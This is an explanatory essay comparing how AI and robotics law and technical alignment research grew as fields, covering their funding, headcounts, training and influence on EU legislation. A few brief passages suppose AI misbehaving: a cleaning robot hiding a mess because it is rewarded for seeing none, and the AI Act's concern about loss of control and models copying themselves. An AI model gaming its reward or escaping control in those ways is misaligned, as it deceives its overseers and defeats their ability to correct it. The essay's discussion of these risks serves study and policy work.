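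### Who paid

Doctrinal scholarship is cheap because a professor who writes about warehouse robots needs only a salary, a library and some free time. Law schools therefore probably paid for most of the field through ordinary academic jobs, and a count of grants would not include that money. Outside money mattered more for things a salary doesn't cover, such as research centres, doctoral students and projects that needed engineers.

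Some of the early outside money came from technology companies. In 2013, Microsoft gave $1.7 million to start the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, which Calo co-founded with two colleagues from outside the law school. Law firms also gave money, though not always to lawyers. In 2016, K&L Gates gave $10 million to Carnegie Mellon University, which has no law school, to study the ethics of AI and other computing technologies.

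The best-known grant programme, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, began in January 2017 with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and other donors. The main recipients were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre that began at the law school. The money was for ethics, social science and public policy as well as law, so only part of it can count as funding for legal scholarship. The programme was also a continuation of cyberlaw, because Berkman Klein had been one of that field's main institutions since the 1990s.

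Some university support was smaller. Vanderbilt's law school, for example, sponsored the free digest of AI papers that began in 2017, through its Program on Law and Innovation.

Critics of corporate funding worried that companies were paying the people who would advise governments on how to regulate them. In July 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group, published a list of 329 public policy papers that it said Google had funded in some way since 2005. Google called the report misleading. It objected that the list included authors whose only link to Google was through an organisation it had supported, and pointed out that Oracle, a rival, helped to fund the watchdog. Some academics on the list denied receiving any money from Google.

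Both sides had a point. Indirect links are weak evidence of influence, but the direct payments still matter, whatever Oracle's motives were. Most of the papers were about internet policy, such as antitrust and copyright, so the list is better evidence about that older field than about robotics law. But the same scholars and centres often moved from internet policy to robotics law and kept their funding relationships.

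Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the broader accusation in The Intercept in 2019 that Silicon Valley had encouraged academic work on "ethical AI", including the Media Lab's own, to head off laws with real penalties. This is harder to test than a list of payments, because a company can influence research without changing anyone's conclusions if it makes some kinds of questions easier to fund than others. Doctrinal scholars can write without a grant, so they may be less exposed to this influence than people who run large centres.

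Public money was more prominent in Europe. The European Union paid for RoboLaw, a research project on regulating robots that ran from 2012 to 2014. The European Research Council later funded Safe & Sound, the Leiden project whose doctoral candidate spoke at We Robot Europe. Such grants pay for several researchers over several years, which creates jobs for people who study little besides AI and robotics law.

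In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and the standards agency NIST put $20 million into an Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University and Morgan State University among its partners. Despite the institute's name, its first director was a computer scientist, and much of its work is about involving the public in the design of AI. As with the 2017 fund, the total is a poor measure of how much money reached legal scholars.

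### Courses, degrees and posts

By 2018 the field had enough established answers to fill a reference book. That year Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo, both early writers on robot law, edited the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, and in 2020 they followed it with a short introduction to the subject. Neither is a casebook, the collection of edited judgments and questions from which American law students usually learn. Courts had decided relatively few cases that depended on how AI behaved, so there was little material for one.

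Evidence on teaching is patchy and tends to mix the law of AI with lawyers' use of it. In 2024 an American Bar Association task force surveyed law schools, and 55 percent of those that responded offered a class devoted to AI. But only 29 of the almost 200 schools the association approves responded, and those most interested in AI were probably the most likely to do so. A class on AI might also teach students to check a chatbot's research without covering who is liable when a robot injures someone.

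Law schools have begun to offer degrees with a specialisation in AI. In 2025, Berkeley's law school started a master's programme with a certificate in AI law and regulation. Its students still earn a general law degree and specialise in AI, as students elsewhere might in tax or environmental law. American law schools normally treat new subjects this way, so the lack of a separate degree is weak evidence about whether the field has matured.

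A professorial chair is a stronger commitment because it can outlast its holder. Canada seems to have been early to create chairs in the field. Ian Kerr held a research chair at Ottawa, and Kristen Thomasen holds one in law, robotics and society at Windsor. Many of the field's other prominent scholars are simply professors of law, and a school that wants someone to teach torts can hire a robotics specialist without advertising for one.

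The field's posts are hard to count, and some apparent institutions depend on one person. The University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* describes an initiative that offers students courses, research projects and symposia. The only staff member it names is Yonathan Arbel, who leads the initiative and had complained with two colleagues that legal scholars offered little on regulating AI as a whole. The initiative focuses particularly on AI safety, which few law schools had treated as a separate subject.

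## How did technical alignment research grow over the same years?

When We Robot first met in 2012, hardly anyone did technical alignment research for a living. A later list of 70 organisations, research groups and individuals in the field has only four entries that date from then or earlier. They are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Fifty-four of the 70 date from 2021 or later.

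Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI with no university post, founded MIRI in 2000. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say they joined the field partly because of his essays on self-improving AI and his Harry Potter fan fiction. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later ran the Oxford institute, published a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up what people need to live, without any hostility toward them, because the materials could become paperclips. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought this worry to a much larger audience.

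Most academics still did not want to be involved in alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed it as "very fringe". Another researcher compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Computer scientists began to join in 2015 and 2016. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, made the first large round of grants for AI safety research, about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk. The next year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues described safety problems that engineers could study with ordinary machine-learning methods. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none. A doctoral student could run experiments on these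 problems, but not on a superintelligence. Also in 2016, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

Much of the work then moved to companies, which offered salaries and computing power that universities could not match. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company still had room for research with no obvious commercial use. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their control over publications from around 2022, as they turned to selling products. Other researchers preferred non-profits, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (both 2021) and Apollo Research (2023). Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023.

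Paul Christiano's career covers most of these stages. He worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and became head of safety at the American government's institute. The two oldest organisations stopped doing technical research in 2024, when the Oxford institute closed and MIRI switched to advocacy.

### How many people work on it?

The most detailed headcount dates from 2025. Its compiler estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, and non-technical work such as policy and advocacy had about 500. In 2022 the same researcher had estimated 300 and 100.

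The compiler searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an informed guess at the number for each. A curve fitted to the technical totals from 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 21 percent a year in staff and 24 percent in organisations. At 21 percent, the number of staff doubles in about 3.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.21). The two headline estimates imply faster growth, from 300 to 600 in three years, but the second list also covered more organisations.

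The curve probably overstates the early totals, and so understates growth, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff. DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people had worked on such risks then, compared with about 50 on the curve, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

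Readers' most serious other objection was that the total covers only people at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out academics who do similar research in ordinary departments. The critic who raised this worked at Berkeley's centre, put its technical staff at 18 rather than the 10 listed, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. However, the list also overcounts in places. One non-profit appears twice, and the non-technical list includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, where an employee guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant subjects.

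The non-technical list also shows how hard it is to say who belongs to the field. It includes the AI Now Institute, where Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community critically, once worked. It omits the Institute for Law & AI, whose lawyers study how law should deal with advanced AI systems, so the count misses some of the people closest to both fields.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. If the technical total grew by 21 percent, it would be about 750, but that may be too low. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish an AI safety research fellowship in 2026, roughly twice the field's entire headcount the year before. But many of these fellowships last only a few months, and not everyone who finishes one gets a job in the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe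 might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people, but the column is mainly about AI companies.

Conference papers show much faster growth. Another project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It counted nine AI safety papers in 2019, or 0.3 percent of that year's total, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3 percent, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Among these AI safety papers, interpretability was the largest topic.

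Most of these papers came from outside the AI safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the project could check had one. A language model will have misclassified some abstracts, but the trend is strong enough to support the critic from Berkeley. Something similar happened in law, where most of the people who wrote about AI did not specialise in it.

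### How the community recruits

A 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues identifies four mechanisms that help explain how such a small group could grow. Ahmed wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, all at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was pouring money into a community that was already close-knit and well placed to have influence.

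The first is online community and career advice. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student worried about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about AI and the future of humanity, and decides on a career in reducing the risks. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading the forums' safety papers in the evening. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described how the careers site 80,000 Hours supports such a path. It judges problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, then lists jobs that readers can apply for. Ahmed added that AI safety now has so much money that it hardly counts as neglected.

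Forecasting is the second mechanism. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that AI safety researchers commonly predict what AI will be able to do by various dates. These predictions affect what people do with their lives. Someone who expects AI to match humans within two years has little reason to start a five-year doctorate, and Hilton suggested that they might not even want to stop to write papers. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up.

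The third mechanism is the research itself. On the forums, researchers build on one another's work quickly, and a newcomer with no academic job can get noticed. This also affects hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

Prize competitions, the fourth mechanism, can reach people who don't work in the field and may not want to. The sponsor sets the question, so even entrants who win nothing have spent time on the problem as the sponsor frames it.

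All four seem plausible, but an ethnography cannot measure how much of the growth each one caused. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* credits the study with a rich description of how the community organises itself, including its shared jargon and outsized influence on policy. A simpler explanation for part of the growth is that the general boom in AI probably helped alignment research, as it had helped AI and robotics law. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and Ahmed said that many previously sceptical people on the fringes of the community suddenly became concerned. Safety's share of conference papers then rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.2 percent in 2024.

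### Money

Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, paid for research as well as community-building. Some of its grants let computer science professors take a semester off from teaching, and Ahmed said the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The fund dissolved within a year, when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt. At the start of the project, Ahmed had asked the other researchers why their work would matter if the whole community disappeared by 2023, but the community kept growing.

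It could do so partly because it had a larger and steadier funder, Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 because it wanted to work with more donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The organisation is also the main funder of Transformer.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of this grantmaking gave shorter forecasts as the first reason for the hurry.

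Individual grants have become very large. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, about six times the size of the $27 million AI ethics and governance fund of 2017. Decisions are also quick. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute.

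The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient Giving with ten other funders. Its figures are often best guesses, and it puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, somewhat above the organisation's own figure. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70 percent of the listed money in 2025 and would supply a little under 60 percent in 2026, so the field would depend less on one donor. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had given nothing in 2025 and expected to give $250 million in 2026, for biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. Critics once objected to Google paying for research on internet policy. The foundation's grants raise a similar concern, because researchers who take them may end up testing the products of a company the foundation partly owns.

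### Training

Alignment research rarely requires the long training of a normal academic career. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes the best-known alternative, a fellowship of about three months in Berkeley or London. Each fellow works on a research project under an experienced mentor and receives housing, a stipend of $1,250 a week, and $2,000 a week for computing. More than 80 percent then receive a funded extension of six to twelve months.

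Since late 2021, 631 researchers have taken part in MATS and helped produce more than 220 papers. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This doesn't show that the programme put them there, because it picks people who already want to enter the field. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so many of its fellows might have found another way in. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, offers better evidence. He says the organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because the programme let its founders get to know and trust one another first.

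MATS's summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS (2026) also announced that it would move to three cohorts a year and add a track for people who want to found or run organisations. The field now has a greater shortage of senior researchers who can supervise beginners than of beginners themselves.

### The two fields on six markers

| Marker | AI and robotics law | Technical alignment research |
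|---|---|---|
| Regular meeting | We Robot, almost every year since 2012 | Mostly workshops at large machine-learning conferences |
| Journals | Specialist journals from 2018, though general law reviews matter more | Preprints, conference papers and the AI Alignment Forum |
| Shared set of cited works | Calo, Balkin, and Richards and Smart; the *Robot Law* volumes | *Superintelligence*, research agendas and forum posts |
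| Textbooks and courses | A research handbook (2018), law school classes and a few specialised degrees | Online courses, campus reading groups and short training programmes |
| Posts and money | Mostly ordinary law professorships, with a few dedicated chairs | Jobs at companies, non-profits and government institutes; over $1 billion from one funder in 2026 |
| Training newcomers | A general law degree, then an academic career | Fellowships of a few months, sometimes after or instead of a doctorate |

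Lawyers had their own conference much earlier than alignment researchers did. The first We Robot was held in 2012, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* found in 2021 that AI safety still had no independent conference. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which dates from 2024, has since started one, but it covers ethics as well as alignment. Alignment researchers may have needed a conference less, because many of them lived in the same few cities and talked online every day, while We Robot's founders had to bring together people who taught at universities hundreds of miles apart.

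The bigger difference is who employs the researchers. A law professor hired to teach torts can start writing about robots without asking anyone, and one with tenure can continue when the subject falls out of fashion. But law schools hire slowly, and a school that wants a second robotics specialist may have to wait for a professor to retire. AI and robotics law therefore grew mainly because people who already had posts added it to their existing subjects.

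Alignment research grew more by creating new jobs. A non-profit with a large grant can hire twenty people in a year, and it can recruit them straight from a fellowship. It can lose them just as quickly if the grant ends, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees had reason to fear in 2022. Company jobs depend less on donors and offer better access to the most capable models, but the employer can change the research agenda or block publication. Neither kind of job is as secure as a tenured law professorship.

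The two fields' ways of publishing widened this difference. Law reviews preferred well-known names, which helped established professors who turned to AI, while forums let outsiders build a reputation from nothing. The difference has weakened because computer science professors are now taking up AI safety, much as law professors took up robots.

### Why articles and headcounts don't compare

The thousands of law articles about AI can't be compared directly with the 600 alignment researchers, because the researchers are counted in full-time equivalents, each a year of somebody's time, and an article may take much less. The HeinOnline collection contains about 477 articles a year for 2016 to 2018. If each took a fifth of its author's year, they would amount to 95 full-time lawyers. Many of the articles only mention AI, so if the part about AI took a twentieth of a year, they would amount to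 24, and nobody knows which estimate is closer.

Counting papers would not give a fair comparison of the two fields, because lawyers mostly write alone or in pairs, while alignment papers can have many more authors. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), a well-known alignment paper on models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, but it would count the same as one professor's article on warehouse robots.

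The number of specialists is a better basis for comparison. In law, the nearest thing to a count is the 28 or so people with more than five HeinOnline articles by 2018. The technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2018 total 134 full-time equivalents, but this overstates their size in 2018 because the list uses later staff numbers. The legal figure is based on publications and the technical one on full-time work, but neither field can have had many more than a hundred specialists at the time.

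## How far did each community shape European legislation?

Shared wording or structure and seats on expert groups are evidence that scholars shaped a law, but their contribution must also have come before the rule was settled. It is hardest to show that legislators, who also hear from companies, campaigners and their own staff, would not have adopted much the same rule anyway.

In the EU, the European Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt it. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse. Scholars who persuaded Parliament in 2017 had therefore influenced only a request for legislation.

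### What passed from RoboLaw to the Parliament

In 2012, RoboLaw, the EU research project on regulating robots, brought together experts in law, engineering, philosophy, regulation and human enhancement. It cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). People who built robots wanted this work done because, as CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* explains, researchers and manufacturers felt unable to judge the risks and duties their work involved until someone had analysed how law and robotics affect each other.

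The team studied one kind of application at a time rather than treating robots as a single category because, as Robohub's *RoboLaw* points out, "robot" comes from science fiction and is not a technical term in engineering or law. The applications were driverless vehicles, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and exoskeletons, and robot companions.

RoboLaw published its guidelines on 22 September 2014, and Parliament heard them two days later at a session on legal affairs. Palmerini, RoboLaw's scientific coordinator, also co-wrote an analysis of the subject for Parliament (Bertolini and Palmerini, 2014). The legal affairs committee set up a working group in 2015. Its rapporteur, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, produced a draft in May 2016, and the full Parliament voted on 16 February 2017. *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, a journal article by Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017),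 came out only that year, so Parliament must have relied more on the project's reports than on its journal publications.

It is harder to say how much of RoboLaw's text Parliament borrowed. The National Law Review reports that the resolution was based on RoboLaw's work, and traces the resolution's definition of a "smart robot" to five features that RoboLaw used to classify robots: autonomy, interaction with humans, nature, environment and task. Parliament's list also includes autonomy, but it is otherwise rather different and could not be derived from RoboLaw's. Under Parliament's definition, a smart robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour, has at least a minor physical form, is not alive, and may also learn from experience.

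The resolution's structure is better evidence of RoboLaw's influence. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) has separate passages on autonomous vehicles, care robots, medical robots, and human repair and enhancement, which correspond closely to RoboLaw's four applications. Parliament added a passage on drones. The resolution does not name RoboLaw and instead cites a study for Parliament's own technology assessment panel. However, in Robohub's *A European perspective on robot law*, an interviewer asked Delvaux how her draft differed from the RoboLaw guidelines, which suggests that people at the time saw a connection.

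Parliament also asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and "risk management", under which the person best able to reduce the risk pays. A study Bertolini wrote for the same committee in 2020 recommended risk management, so at least one RoboLaw researcher kept advising Parliament for years.

The roles, dates and structure are therefore good evidence of RoboLaw's influence. Parliament would probably have addressed robotics without RoboLaw, since the resolution also mentions fast-growing robot sales and regulation under way in the United States, Japan, China and South Korea. RoboLaw seems to have influenced the content of the resolution more than Parliament's decision to address robotics.

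The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission* (2016) also contained a trace of the worries that motivated early alignment research. It warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten people's control over their creation, and perhaps their survival. In the final resolution, Parliament kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The draft came two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but by then a politician could have read about the idea in a newspaper.

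### Electronic personality

In the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, compensation funds, limited liability for people who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last option, which became the most famous part of the resolution, was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most sophisticated would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

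A robot would not need to be conscious to be a person in this sense. A company is a legal person because it can own money, make contracts and be sued. If the tidying robot that pulled a chair from under a dinner guest were an electronic person, the guest would sue the robot by its registration number and receive compensation from money that the manufacturer or the family had set aside in its name. The guest would not have to find out whose mistake caused the accident.

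But the other options on the list would already have achieved most of this. Once there is a register and a fund, a statute can simply let victims claim from the fund, as Karnow had suggested with the Turing Registry in 1996. Personality would mainly add a named defendant, at the risk of protecting the humans behind it. If the robot's fund held €50,000 and the guest's injuries cost €200,000, the manufacturer could argue that the remaining debt was the robot's. (Nothing in the resolution refers to Karnow's 1994 article on "electronic personalities", and two people can easily arrive at the same phrase.)

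Delvaux told the plenary that robots are not human beings, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution states that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Press reports that Parliament wanted to give robots rights were therefore wrong.

Parliament nearly dropped the idea of electronic personality. An amendment to delete it failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. Parliament did vote, by 328 to 286, to remove a call for a debate on basic income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reports that Delvaux was disappointed and blamed a coalition of the right for refusing an open debate.

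The European Parliament adopted the whole resolution by 396 votes to 123, according to its minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). Agence Europe gives the same figures, with 85 abstentions. The Parliament's official online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but those figures come from a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage about who could be liable for a robot's acts. The resolution needed a majority of all members, then 376 votes, so it passed with 20 to spare.

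Legal scholars had advised against electronic personality before the vote. In a study for the legal affairs committee, the French law professor Nathalie Nevejans called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" and blamed science fiction for its appeal, Out-Law News reported. She also signed an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, whose first signatories included more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics from 14 countries.

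The letter's technical objection is that Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots and had misunderstood what it means for them to be unpredictable or to learn. Its legal objection is that none of three models for a robot's status would work. A robot that was a person in the way a human is might claim rights to dignity, pay or citizenship. If it were a person in the way a company is, humans would have to represent and direct it. The experts thought that the third model, the trust, which was Solum's example from 1992, would also need a human in the end.

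The experts' comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because Parliament could have required every electronic person to have a human representative. They had a stronger case for doubting that the new status was necessary, and the Commission's later advisers agreed with them on this. The Commission dropped the idea, but the letter may not have been the reason, since the plans it had announced in May 2017, almost a year before the letter, already contained no legal status for robots. In October 2020 Parliament reversed course, saying that any change to liability law should start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

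Parliament also asked for a European agency for robotics and AI, but the Commission rejected the idea and offered a high-level advisory body instead. The Commission was more receptive to Parliament's requests on liability.

### Liability after the robots

In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on liability and new technologies. One part of it consisted mostly of law professors, including Bernhard Koch of Innsbruck, an established tort scholar, and Ryan Abbott of Surrey, who had written about AI as an inventor. In their November 2019 report, they said it was unnecessary to make autonomous systems legal persons, because the law could assign the harm these systems cause to existing people and companies.

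The group recommended that manufacturers be liable for defects that appear after a sale if they still control the product through updates. It also said that if a device should have recorded what it did but has no log, the missing evidence should count against the person responsible for it. Finally, it recommended that people who operate risky technology in public places, such as drones or driverless vehicles, be strictly liable for the damage it causes.

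The EU adopted much of the advice about manufacturers. The new Product Liability Directive, from October 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers remain responsible for updates they control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this was likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

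The directive also covers the warehouse robot that keeps learning. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after its sale, and the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that follows. The robot's maker can therefore no longer expect to escape liability simply because the robot learned the dangerous movement in somebody else's warehouse. This directly addresses the problem that Calo called emergence.

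The evidence for scholarly influence is fairly strong. The Commission appointed the scholars, they reported three years before it proposed the directive in 2022, and several of their recommendations appear in the directive. But the EU would have had to revise the old directive eventually, because it dated from 1985 and courts could not agree whether it covered software. The Commission had also begun to evaluate the old directive before replying to Parliament's resolution. The scholars probably had more effect on the details than on the decision to reform.

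Their advice about operators did not become EU law. Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in October 2020. But the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed alongside the new product rules in 2022, would have helped claimants while still requiring them to prove that someone was at fault.

A job applicant whom a company's software unfairly rejects has no physical injury, so the product liability rules do not help. Under the proposed directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant then showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the software's decision. The company could have tried to disprove the link.

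In September 2024, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, published an impact assessment for Parliament that recommended widening the proposal into a law on software generally. Five months later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hacker had an official role and good timing, but as a scholar he could only advise legislators on how a rule might work, not vote in the Council.

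Alignment researchers played very little part in this. None of the legal experts in the group came from their field, although unpredictable behaviour was central to the group's report. The influential lawyers were mostly specialists in tort and contract who had taken up AI, and only some of them belonged to the community around We Robot.

### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

The AI Act began as a product safety law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 placed most of the duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems. But a supplier cannot know everything about how a customer will use its software. A program that flags suspicious benefit claims may do little harm if an experienced official checks every case, but a great deal of harm if the office cuts off payments automatically.

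A fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA, makes the organisation that uses the system consider this beforehand. Article 27 of the Act would require a city that buys the benefits program to describe how its staff will use it, for how long and how often, and who is likely to be affected. The city would also have to identify the risks to those people, explain how humans will oversee the program, and say what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

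Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, credits Parliament with securing the duty to assess the impact of AI on fundamental rights. In Mantelero's view, the Commission had emphasised these rights but failed to build them properly into its system of risk levels. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, had worked on such assessments for years and published a book about them, *Beyond Data*, in 2022.

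The FRIA had precedents, and Mantelero does not claim to have invented it. Companies already carried out human rights impact assessments for projects such as a mine in Eritrea, and data protection law has a similar assessment for personal data. In 2019 the Commission's high-level expert group on AI recommended an assessment wherever a system might harm fundamental rights. Its 52 members included the law professor Karen Yeung and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. In 2021 the Dutch government published its own version for algorithms, which researchers at Utrecht University had written. Later that year, more than a hundred civil society organisations called for a duty to carry out such assessments.

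The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) had too many advocates to trace it to one scholar. Legal academics did much of the work of making it usable, and Parliament might have found the idea less attractive if nobody had shown how to carry one out.

In September 2023 the Brussels Privacy Hub, a university research centre, published an appeal to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act, and over 150 academics signed it. Parliament had already put the FRIA in its version of the Act that June, so the appeal can't have given it the idea. But the Council's version didn't require one, and the two had to agree on a final text. The appeal may have made it harder for the negotiators to drop the FRIA, though Parliament's own team was already committed to it.

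The final text gave the signatories only part of what they wanted:

| What the academics asked for | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Clear criteria for assessing the effect on rights | Six things to describe, and a questionnaire from the EU's AI Office, but no method for judging how serious an effect is |
| Public summaries of the results | Public authorities must register a summary, while banks and insurers need not |
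| Participation by affected people, especially vulnerable ones | No duty, though the preamble encourages it |
| A role for independent public authorities in the assessment or in audits | The user notifies an authority, which does not have to approve the assessment |

The negotiators also reduced the number of organisations that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament had wanted nearly all users of high-risk systems to do so. Article 27 covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses software to rank job applicants is exempt, even though the Act classes the software as high-risk.

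Scholars may have more influence on how the Act is applied. Mantelero calls the lack of models for identifying and assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act, and warns that a traditional human rights assessment cannot simply be transferred to AI. In January 2025 Catalonia's data protection authority published a model it had developed with him. A city official who has to fill in the forms will probably look more closely at a worked example than at the appeal.

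No one has to complete the fundamental rights impact assessments required by Article 27 of the AI Act yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, and Article 27 now applies from 2 December 2027.

### General-purpose AI and the Code of Practice

The AI safety community had its clearest success in the rules for general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. A language model has no single intended use, so its developer might have had few duties while a small company that adapted it for recruitment had many.

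The Future of Life Institute, which had funded early safety research, began lobbying for rules on general-purpose AI in 2021. That November, the Council's Slovenian presidency added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act, but mainly to exempt it. By December 2022, the Council instead wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to it. The Council had negotiated this version before ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so the chatbot can't have been the only reason for the rules.

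The Future of Life Institute made rules for very powerful AI far more urgent to European legislators, who had already been discussing such models. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A few weeks later, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, replied with their own letter. They did not support every point, but promised rules designed for very powerful AI. Legislators rarely say so openly that a campaign has affected their work.

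Legal scholar Hacker and two colleagues argued in 2023 that the law should focus on high-risk uses rather than the underlying model, with some exceptions such as transparency. They reasoned that a model's developer cannot foresee and prevent every misuse, while a hospital or an employer knows what it is using the model for. The opposing argument is that some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, regulating how hospitals and employers use it will do little to reduce that risk.

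In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose AI models with self-regulation. The final compromise, a month later, created two levels of obligations. All developers of these models must provide technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also designate others.

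The Act's preamble uses vocabulary that clearly came from alignment research. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible systemic risks, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. Nothing similar appeared in the 2021 proposal. The Act does not cite any papers, so the wording does not show which researchers influenced it.

The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their obligations. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting:

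| Part of the Code | Chairs and vice-chairs | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Nuria Oliver, Rishi Bommasani | Computer science |
| Copyright | Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard | Law |
| Assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl | AI research, AI governance, and the UK's AI safety institute |
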